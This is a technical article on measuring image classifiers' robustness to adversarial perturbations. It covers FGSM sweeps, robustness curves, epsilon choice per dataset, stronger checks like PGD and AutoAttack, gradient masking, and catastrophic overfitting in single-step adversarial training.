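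Accuracy at an epsilon of zero is the model's ordinary accuracy, and models can rank differently there than at the next epsilon tested. Kurakin and colleagues trained one ImageNet network normally and another partly on images altered by a single signed step towards a random label. The normal network classified 76.8% of unaltered images correctly, and the other network 76.4%. At an epsilon of 2 levels out of 255, the normal network got 40.7% right and the other 73.0%.

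Comparing models' robustness also requires testing each one on perturbations computed from its own gradients. Kurakin and colleagues made FGSM images at epsilon 16 using the gradients of an Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, and tested several networks on them. The source network misclassified 65% of the images, while a second Inception v3 that differed only in its random initialization and the order of its training examples misclassified 52%. On images made from its own gradients, the second network misclassified 66%. Testing both networks only on the first one's images would have made the first look much more fragile, although the two were about equally vulnerable.

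### The ideal curve and the FGSM curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed the curve as a replacement for a single robustness figure. For a classifier $f$ and a chosen norm, they plot the share of cases in which at least one input within distance $\epsilon$ of the original gets a wrong answer:

$$R(\epsilon) = P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\big).$$

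Accuracy under the strongest possible attack is $1 - R(\epsilon)$. A margin curve counts every change in the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. All margin curves start at zero, which makes it easier to compare models with different accuracies on unperturbed inputs.

By this definition, accuracy can never rise as epsilon grows, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. FGSM tests only one point per image at each epsilon, so its curve is an upper bound on the true accuracy and can rise. To tighten this bound with little extra computation, an evaluator can count an image as misclassified at a given epsilon if FGSM fooled the model at that value or any smaller one on the grid. The smaller perturbations also lie within the limit, so the corrected curve is at least as close to the true one.

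The choice of norm also affects the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the epsilon axis. With a curved boundary, it can change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, the boundary is a parabola and a handful of points all lie at a Euclidean distance of 1 from it. The points all fail together at epsilon 1 in L2, but they fail one group after another in L-infinity because their L-infinity distances to the parabola differ. A curve drawn with FGSM describes robustness to changes limited in L-infinity, and it may have little in common with the same model's L2 curve.

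### Choosing epsilon values for a dataset

The usual perturbation strengths are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reason for these values in the literature. The MNIST values are about ten times larger than the CIFAR-10 ones. For example, *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses FGSM at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, with both datasets scaled from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues mostly use between 2 and 16 levels, close to the CIFAR-10 range.

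One good reason for the difference is how close images of different classes are in each dataset. Risse and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between the two closest such images. They argue that once epsilon reaches this distance, an attacker can turn one image into the other, and any classifier must give up some accuracy to gain robustness. The conflict actually begins at half this distance, because an attacker can then turn either image into the one midway between them, and any label a classifier gives that midpoint is wrong for one of the two. The table gives the full and half distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

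| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Half, in levels of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels) | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 9 |

An epsilon of 0.3 is well within the limit for MNIST, where any two images of different digits have at least one pixel that changes almost fully from black to white. The same epsilon is more than twice the limit for CIFAR-10. For the traffic signs, even the commonly used epsilon of 8 levels is only just within the limit. Each limit depends on a single pair of images, so a classifier could still do well on the rest of the dataset at a somewhat larger epsilon. The limits also don't show where the interesting part of a curve lies below them.

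For undefended networks, the error rate rises steeply at very low perturbation strengths. Risse and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found an error rate of 60% at 1 level and 99% at 4 levels. A grid of 2, 4 and 8 levels would mostly show the range where accuracy is already near its lowest. Spacing the values by a constant factor, say from a quarter of a level to 16 levels, covers both the steep part and the values that other papers use.

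If some of the models were trained against a particular epsilon, the grid of test strengths should extend beyond it. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves change slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond the distance used in training, which would give a good score at 0.1 but little protection against larger changes.

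### Error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2014

The first published FGSM results tested each model at only one epsilon. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the following error rates on MNIST at epsilon 0.25. The confidence column shows the average probability each model assigned to its answers under attack, except for the radial basis function network, where the average covers only wrong answers.

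| Model | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Goodfellow and colleagues included the Boltzmann machine to test whether a model that also learns what digits look like would resist adversarial examples. It misclassified only 0.88% of unaltered digits, so it had learned the task well, but it was no more resistant to the attack. They averaged twelve networks to test whether adversarial examples depend on quirks of individual networks, which averaging would cancel out. The average misclassified adversarial examples as often as a single network did. When the attack used the gradient of only one of the twelve, the average still misclassified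 87.9% of the images.

The radial basis function network looks like the exception. Its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on its mistakes, so a user could reject those answers. Some of this contrast arises because the models' confidence figures are not quite comparable. A softmax output's ten probabilities must add up to one, so the most probable label always gets at least 10%. A radial basis function network scores each label separately, so all ten scores can be near zero. Its 55.4% error rate is still the lowest in the table by a wide margin, although Goodfellow and colleagues add that such networks generalise poorly.

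On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images at epsilon 0.1 and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. This epsilon applies to preprocessed inputs, so the result is not directly comparable with later ones at 8 pixel levels.

Each dataset was tested at only one epsilon, so these figures don't show how quickly the models' errors increased with perturbation strength. Softmax regression was close to complete failure at 0.25, and a much smaller perturbation might have caused nearly as many errors.

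### The near-flat curve on ImageNet

Surveys often cite Kurakin and colleagues' finding that FGSM gives a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for epsilon between 2 and 32. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's most probable label is wrong. A sixteenfold increase in epsilon therefore adds at most six percentage points. The table shows accuracy from the same paper for three normally trained networks at different values of epsilon, in levels. The second and third rows use the targeted form of the attack, aimed at the least likely label.

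| Attack and network | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Inception v3 | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Step to least likely label, Inception v3 | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step to least likely label, deeper network | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

The network in the first row had trained for fewer steps than the others. Its accuracy drops by 36 points between perturbation strengths 0 and 2, and by 4 points between 2 and 16. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.4 points, so the 4-point drop is too large to be noise. However, the grid has no values between 0 and 2, where most of the accuracy loss occurs.

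Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended the range of epsilon to 128 intensity levels. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest epsilon. Accuracy then stayed roughly the same up to 32 and fell to almost zero by 128. They attribute the final drop to noise, which at such strengths destroys the image's content, so that people can't recognise it either.

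That accounts for the end of the curve. The flat stretch needs a different explanation, and the most plausible one is that the linear approximation fails over longer steps. Images close to a boundary change label at an epsilon of 2 or less, and for the others, going further in the same direction gains little. Kurakin and colleagues also ran an attack that changes pixels by one level at a time and recomputes the gradient after each change, aiming for the least likely label. It brought accuracy down from 23.3% at epsilon 2 to 0.7% at epsilon 16. The errors were within reach, and the single step missed them. (Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack, can also produce a flat FGSM curve.)

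In the second row of the table, accuracy rises from 27.2% at 8 levels to 29.5% at 16. The test set is the same, so the network misclassified at least 1,150 images at 8 levels that it classified correctly at 16. A flat curve can therefore occur when the network misclassifies some new images but classifies others correctly again. The corrected count described earlier would exclude these recoveries, so accuracy at 16 levels would be at most 27.2%.

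An attacker may still gain from a larger epsilon even where the curve is flat. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often images that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled another. When epsilon rose from 8 to 16 levels, the number of images that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the second network grew by more than 20%. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that weaknesses specific to one network account for fewer of the successful attacks as epsilon grows.

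Inception models of different designs did not differ much. At an epsilon of 16 levels, the error under FGSM was 65% and 66% for the two copies of Inception v3, 70% for a version with a smoother activation function, and 62% for the newer Inception v4. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so a difference of three or four points could be due to chance. On the full test set, the deeper network in the table did better than the standard one by two to three points at every epsilon above zero. Widening the layers had a less regular effect. When Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters from half to twice the normal number, robustness under normal training peaked at an intermediate size.

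### How visible the change becomes

A common measure of image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the pixel range with the average squared change and uses a logarithmic scale in decibels. Higher values mean a smaller change. For FGSM without clipping, the average squared change is $\epsilon^2$ if no entry of the gradient is zero. On a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} = -20 \log_{10} \epsilon .$$

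Doubling epsilon always costs about 6 decibels.

| Epsilon (levels) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (decibels) | 42.1 | 36.1 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

Kurakin and colleagues used perturbations of at most 16 levels in their other experiments because people see changes this small as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Clipping raises the PSNR somewhat, by 3 decibels if it cancels the perturbation at half of the pixels, as it might on MNIST.

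The formula does not depend on the model or the image. If two models are attacked with FGSM at the same epsilon, the PSNR of their attacked images can differ only because of clipping and zero gradients, so PSNR adds almost nothing to a comparison between them. PSNR is also a poor guide across datasets. MNIST digits are still easy to read at 0.25, where the unclipped PSNR is 12 decibels, far lower than at 16 levels, the limit Kurakin and colleagues chose for photographs. Göpfert and colleagues make a related objection to all norms, because whether a person notices a change depends on the image it is added to, while a norm gives the change the same size wherever it is added. Noise of 8 levels stands out more in a clear sky than in foliage. Scores that compare local patterns, such as the structural similarity index, can reflect this difference.

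FGSM moves every pixel by the full amount allowed, which gives the lowest PSNR of any perturbation within the same L-infinity limit. Kurakin and colleagues observed that attacks with many small steps make finer changes, which leave the picture intact at values of epsilon where FGSM ruins it.

Some defences rely on the link between distance and visible damage. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) presents a way to match an image against a database using short digests. The digests reveal whether the total upward and downward changes between two images are both below a threshold. Anyone who wants to avoid a match has to exceed that threshold, which is meant to damage the image visibly. A perturbation spread evenly over all pixels, like that of FGSM, exceeds it with the smallest possible change to each pixel. At a tolerance of 1% per pixel,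 an epsilon of 3 levels would be enough, and few people would notice it. A tolerance of 14% would require about 36 levels. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, raising the tolerance from 1% to 14% increases the computing time per block from 0.0128 to 0.2641 seconds.

### When curves cross

Göpfert and colleagues plot curves for an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which the perturbation strength determines which of two linear classifiers is more accurate. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. One classifier averages the weak features, and the other uses only the strong one.

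Suppose $d = 900$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.95$. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900} = 1/30$, and its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An FGSM step shifts every weak feature by $\epsilon$ in the wrong direction, and so shifts their average by the same amount. The accuracy becomes $\Phi(30(0.1 - \epsilon))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, and no step smaller than 1 can change its sign.

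| Epsilon | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weak features | 99.9% | 99.2% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Strong feature alone | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The curves cross at a perturbation strength of about 0.045, so the first classifier would look like the better choice if tested only at 0.02 but useless if tested only at 0.10. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation of a given strength for two-label linear models, so a flaw in the attack can't explain the crossing.

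Real networks behave in the same way. Risse and colleagues used PGD to compare five CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The first was trained normally, and the second was trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learned (adversarial training). The third was trained to minimise a provable upper limit on its loss under attack. The fourth combined adversarial training with a penalty that pushes boundaries away from the data, and the fifth used a similar penalty for several norms at once. The table gives accuracies calculated from their error rates.

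| Training | 1 level | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable limit | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Boundary penalty and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1 level, third at 4 levels and fourth at 8 levels, where it is just behind the penalty for several norms. Based on linear interpolation between the measured points, it falls behind the provable method at about 2 levels, one of the standard test values for CIFAR-10. Testing only at that value would have shown the two methods to be about equal.

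Risse and colleagues also prove that testing two classifiers at a finite set of epsilon values can't guarantee how they rank at other values. For any two finite sets of epsilon values with no member in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is better at every value in one set and the second is better at every value in the other. The construction is artificial, and the curves of real classifiers don't keep crossing indefinitely. Of 22 robustness papers they counted at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single epsilon.

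### Comparisons of newer kinds of model

Recent studies have used FGSM sweeps to test models that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) attacked MNIST classifiers at epsilons from 0 to 0.05. The thesis focuses on random-set networks, which assign degrees of belief to sets of labels, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single labels. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) compares this model with a standard convolutional network, a Bayesian neural network (which averages its predictions over many plausible settings of the weights) and an ensemble (which averages the predictions of several networks).

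On MNIST, the Bayesian network is the most accurate at small epsilons, but its accuracy then drops sharply below that of the random-set network, which stays nearly constant. On CIFAR-10, the random-set network is the most accurate as the perturbations grow. The paper repeats the comparison with PGD, using ten steps of one level each. The Bayesian network again does well on MNIST at epsilons of 0.005 and 0.01. Its accuracy then falls, as does that of the standard network and the ensemble, and the random-set network again does best at higher values.

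The agreement between the two attacks makes the result more credible, but three things weaken the evidence. The largest epsilon in the thesis, 0.05, is only half of the smaller standard value for MNIST, so even the "higher" values are low, and the curves may cross again at larger epsilons. Unless PGD starts from a random point, its ten steps of one intensity level can move a pixel by at most 0.039, so it could not reach the full epsilon above that value. The random-set network is also trained on belief values instead of a single correct label. If the attack followed the gradient of that loss, the models were attacked on different objectives, and the nearly constant accuracy may only mean that following this gradient was a poor way to change the final prediction.

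*Perturbing the Phase* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) compares ordinary networks with complex-valued ones, whose weights and activations are complex numbers. Such networks suit radar and magnetic resonance data, where each measurement has a magnitude and a phase. The sign of a complex number $z$ is $z/|z|$, so complex FGSM moves each entry by epsilon in the direction of its gradient in the complex plane. Applying ordinary FGSM to the real and imaginary parts separately would move each part by epsilon and the whole entry by up to $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. Defining the attack on complex entries gives both kinds of network the same limit on how far each entry can move.

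One study trained real-valued and complex-valued versions of two image classifiers, ResNet and ConvNeXt, on satellite radar images and prostate scans, then attacked them with FGSM and three extensions of it. On the radar images, performance began to fall at an epsilon of 0.005, and the complex-valued networks were more robust at every strength. On the prostate scans, the ResNets' performance dropped sharply above an epsilon of 0.0001, and the complex-valued version was again more robust. The real-valued ConvNeXt was much more robust than the complex-valued one on these scans at almost every strength, but adversarial training removed most of that advantage.

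With normal training, the complex networks were ahead in three of the four pairs. (The discussion in *Perturbing the Phase* counts one exception in one place and two in another.) This is modest evidence for a general advantage, and the attack results cast some doubt on it. Eilers and colleagues also designed an attack that can change only the phase of each entry. The unrestricted attack can make all the same changes, yet the multi-step versions of the phase attack did more damage than the unrestricted ones. On the radar images they reduced every network's score to zero at strengths of 0.01 or more, which the unrestricted attacks never did. The unrestricted attacks must therefore have missed more damaging perturbations within their own limit, and the gap between a real and a complex network's curves may partly reflect how easily the attack finds damaging perturbations for each.

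Eilers and colleagues divide each score by the model's score without an attack, so all curves start at 1. This isolates the effect of the attack, but it can reverse a ranking. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 45% accuracy scores 0.5, while one that falls from 70% to 42% scores 0.6, even though the first still classifies more images correctly. Readers need the original accuracies to work out which model is more accurate under attack.

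### Reducing a curve to one number

Researchers who compare many models usually want a single figure for each. Accuracy at one epsilon is the simplest, and the easiest to compare across papers if they use the same epsilon. It works well when something outside the experiment, such as a sensor's precision, sets the limit on perturbation size. Otherwise, the choice of epsilon can determine which model scores best, as it does with the CIFAR-10 networks above.

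The area under the curve uses all the values. Write $\epsilon^*$ for the smallest epsilon at which an attack succeeds on a given image, with $\epsilon^* = 0$ if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. Accuracy at $t$ is then the probability that $\epsilon^* > t$, and the area up to a largest value $\epsilon_{max}$ is

$$\int_0^{\epsilon_{max}} P(\epsilon^* > t)\, dt = E\big[\min(\epsilon^*, \epsilon_{max})\big].$$

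The area is therefore the average smallest successful epsilon, with any value above $\epsilon_{max}$ counted as $\epsilon_{max}$. Dividing by $\epsilon_{max}$ gives an average accuracy, which still depends on where the grid ends. When the points measured by Risse and colleagues are joined with straight lines, the average accuracy from 1 to 8 levels is 41% for the provable method, 35% for the boundary penalty with adversarial training, and 32% for adversarial training alone. The range starts at 1 level because their comparison has no value at zero. If it ends at 4 levels, the last two methods are almost tied at about 47%. If it ends at 2 levels, adversarial training alone is ahead of the provable method, 57% to 55%.

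The median smallest successful epsilon is the strength at which the curve passes through 50%, so that half of the images are misclassified. It doesn't depend on where the grid ends, as long as the curve falls to 50% within it. By the same interpolation, it is 2.5 levels for the provable method, 2.2 for adversarial training and 2.1 for the boundary penalty with adversarial training. The last two rank in the opposite order by area up to 8 levels, because the median ignores the curve beyond the halfway point, where adversarial training performs poorly. Finding the median also requires a fine grid around the 50% point. The normally trained Inception v3 passes 50% between 0 and 2 levels, where Kurakin and colleagues have no measurements. Their network trained on steps towards random labels still classifies 72.5% of images correctly at 16 levels, so its median is off the grid.

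Under FGSM, a model can misclassify an image at one epsilon and classify it correctly at the next. The area formula and the reading of the median are valid only if misclassified images stay misclassified at larger epsilons, so both require the corrected count. Even then, the result overestimates the true $\epsilon^*$, by an amount that may differ between models. Risse and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves. A table of accuracy at every epsilon also allows this comparison and lets readers compute whichever summary they prefer.

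## Checks against stronger attacks

Accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation of the same size, because FGSM tests only one point in the box of allowed perturbations. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that box has $2^{3072}$ corners, and accuracy under the worst perturbation may be far lower. Finding that perturbation is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. Researchers instead tighten the bound by running stronger attacks.

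FGSM overestimates robustness by very different amounts on different models, so its curves can rank models incorrectly. On the ordinarily trained ImageNet networks described above, a single step of 16 levels overestimated accuracy by almost 30 points. On a network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on FGSM examples, the average loss under a strong attack stayed within 5% of the loss under FGSM for most of the training run.

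### Projected gradient descent

The standard stronger attack, PGD, recomputes the gradient after every small step. It starts from a random point in the box and repeats one update:

$$x^{(0)} = x + \eta, \quad \eta_i \sim U(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and then to the valid range. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, $\epsilon$ is 8 levels and each step is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient is positive for two steps, it moves to 107 and then to 108, because 109 is clipped to the limit. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel goes back to 106. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. PGD with a single step, $\alpha = \epsilon$ and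 no random start is the same as FGSM.

The limit has to apply to the distance from the original image. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) gives the formula with the box centred on the current point $x^{(t)}$, which, taken literally, would let the perturbation grow at every step.

The random start helps because the gradient at the original image may be unusual and different starting points can lead to different peaks of the loss. Evaluators often run PGD from several starts and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used 10 starts with 50 steps of 2 levels each, which takes 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. Papers write this attack as PGD-50-10, and a ten-step attack from a single start as PGD-10.

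PGD is usually a stronger attack than FGSM, but it isn't guaranteed to be stronger on every image. It can converge to a local maximum of the loss that is lower than the loss FGSM reaches. An evaluator can account for this by counting an image as misclassified if either attack fools the model.

### What AutoAttack adds

A PGD result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss that the attack maximizes, so poor settings can make a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss computed from differences between the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point at which the label changes.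 The fourth, Square, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. It uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, used more than twenty methods to train networks of one design and attacked all of them at 8 levels. Four of their CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack matters. LIET and SSAT are training methods that use single-step attacks.

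| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% |
| SSAT | 51.5% | 38.3% |
| PGD | 46.3% | 44.3% |

SSAT scores five points higher than plain PGD training under PGD-50 but six points lower under AutoAttack. In tests by You and Lee, the same method, which they call FGSM-CKPT, scored 37.4% under PGD-50-10 and 37.2% under AutoAttack. The two groups used different training settings, so their networks are not directly comparable, but their AutoAttack scores differ by about one point and their PGD scores by fourteen.

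Most of AutoAttack's strength seems to come from its two PGD variants. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that adding FAB and Square lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points. However, Square matters most for networks with misleading gradients, and the networks in that paper showed no other sign of them.

### When half a step does more damage

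A full FGSM step can pass over a peak in the loss and land where the loss is low again. Suppose that a two-label model has the following loss at a distance of $t$ levels along the FGSM direction:

$$J(t) = 0.9 - 0.0375\,(t-4)^2 .$$

The model is wrong when the probability of the correct label is below one half, which means a loss above 0.693.

| Step (levels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
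| Linear prediction of the loss | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| Actual loss | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right |

With an epsilon of 8 levels, FGSM ends at a loss of 0.30, the same as at the start, and the image counts as robust. With an epsilon of 4, it reaches the peak of the loss and fools the model. That smaller perturbation is also allowed at epsilon 8, so the model is just as vulnerable there. PGD with steps of 2 levels, starting from the original image, moves to 2 and then to 4, where it stops because the gradient is zero.

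The slope at the start is 0.3 per level and the second derivative is −0.075, so by the earlier formula for negative curvature, the peak is at $0.3/0.075 = 4$ levels. If a sweep includes 4 levels as well as 8, the corrected count from the previous section detects this error. SSAT's training procedure checks several distances along the single-step direction because the peak can come before the full step. Neither check can detect a harmful perturbation that lies off the line, and SSAT's AutoAttack score suggests that searching one line is not enough.

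### Gradients that hide the weakness

Gradient masking can make FGSM fail at every epsilon, and simple rescaling can cause it. If the score of the toy cat classifier from the first section is multiplied by 100, all of the model's answers stay the same, and so do the perturbations that change them. The score for the cat image rises from 0.32 to 32, which puts the probability of "cat" within about $10^{-14}$ of 1. Software that works with 32-bit numbers rounds this to exactly 1. The factor $p - 1$ in the gradient is then zero, so the sign is zero at every pixel and FGSM returns the original image. The model appears perfectly robust on this image when tested with FGSM, but the perturbation of 0.1 computed in the first section still turns "cat" into "dog".

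Here, taking the gradient of the score instead of the loss would solve the problem, which is one reason to include an attack that doesn't rely on cross-entropy. Other models have nonzero gradients that point in useless directions. Many early defences looked strong until someone ran a better attack. Wong and colleagues list several, and mention Athalye and colleagues among the researchers who broke many proposed defences in 2018.

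A short iterative attack can fail in the same way as FGSM. Pan tracked a network as it lost robustness during training. The network's accuracy under three PGD steps of 2 levels each rose to 86%, but a ten-step attack broke it. Pan attributes the high score to masking, although three such steps from the original image can move a pixel by only 6 of the 8 permitted levels.

Label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the correct label reveals that label, makes a model look robust in a different way. For a linear two-label model with weights $w$ and $y = \pm 1$, the perturbation is $-\epsilon y \cdot \text{sign}(w)$, so every image in one class gets the same pattern and every image in the other gets its negative. A flexible network trained on such images can learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the rest of the image. Its accuracy may then be higher on attacked images than on clean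 ones, which is impossible for true worst-case accuracy because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Computing the perturbation from the model's own prediction instead of the true label, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend, prevents label leaking. An attack with many steps should also leak less information about the label, because its final perturbation depends more on the individual image.

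### Training on single-step examples

These problems are most serious in networks that learned from FGSM examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this kind of training in 2014, with an objective that gives equal weight to the loss on clean and perturbed images:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(\theta,\, x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\, y\big).$$

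Adversarial training recomputes the perturbation at every training step against the current parameters. On MNIST at epsilon 0.25, it reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

The 17.9% error rate measures resistance only to the attack used in training. The same experiments suggest that it understates the network's vulnerability. Perturbations computed from the original network's gradients gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, higher than perturbations computed from its own gradients. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who uses perturbations computed from another model, so FGSM was missing some harmful perturbations. The gap is small and doesn't show how much more damage PGD would have done.

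Researchers later turned to PGD for adversarial training. With $N$ attack steps, PGD needs $N$ extra gradient computations per batch, compared with one for FGSM. In 2020, Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM but started the single step from a random point in the box of allowed perturbations. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against an epsilon of 8 pixel levels and tested them with PGD-50-10, which uses 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

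| Start of the training attack | Step size (levels) | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 0.0% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8 | 38.9% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8 | 42.4% |
| Random point | 8 | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10 | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16 | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps, for comparison | | 50.7% |

The first network classified 85.2% of clean images correctly, so testing it only on clean images would not have revealed a problem. Wong and colleagues describe their method as equal to PGD training, based on an earlier PGD result of 45.8%. In their own comparison, PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than their method but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

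### The sudden collapse

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the first and sixth rows "catastrophic overfitting". Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it during training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so anyone monitoring only FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

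Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving each final perturbation to a corner of the box, where FGSM's perturbations lie. The resulting network scored 50.6% under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the box isn't necessary. Their explanation is that random starts make the perturbation shorter. In $d$ dimensions, its expected L2 length is at most

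$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}} .$$

With an epsilon of 8 and a step of 10 levels, the random-start perturbation has a length of about $7.1\sqrt{d}$, compared with $8\sqrt{d}$ for a plain FGSM step. A step of 16 brings the length back to $8\sqrt{d}$, and the random-start network collapsed at that setting. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7 levels and no random start reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for random starts and 36.4% for the full step.

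Shorter steps help because the linear approximation is more accurate over them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how linear the loss is inside the box by its gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$E\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x),\, \nabla_x J(x + \eta)\big)\big], \qquad \eta_i \sim U(-\epsilon, \epsilon).$$

A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout the box, so FGSM finds the best perturbation. A value near 0 means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the points around it. Gradient alignment fell sharply when the network collapsed. The network had become so nonlinear locally that the training attack no longer found harmful perturbations. As in the curve above, the loss was low at the end of the step and high elsewhere in the box.

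In these experiments, random starts raised the largest workable epsilon from 6 to 9 levels, but the collapse still occurred at 10, where accuracy under PGD was zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. GradAlign prevented the collapse at larger epsilons too.

### Single-step training since 2020

Many other remedies followed. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size. Some researchers perturb hidden layers. The table compares these remedies under one training schedule, using Pan and Yao's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, averaged over three runs.

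| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| Random start | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM (more noise, no clipping of the perturbation) | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 |

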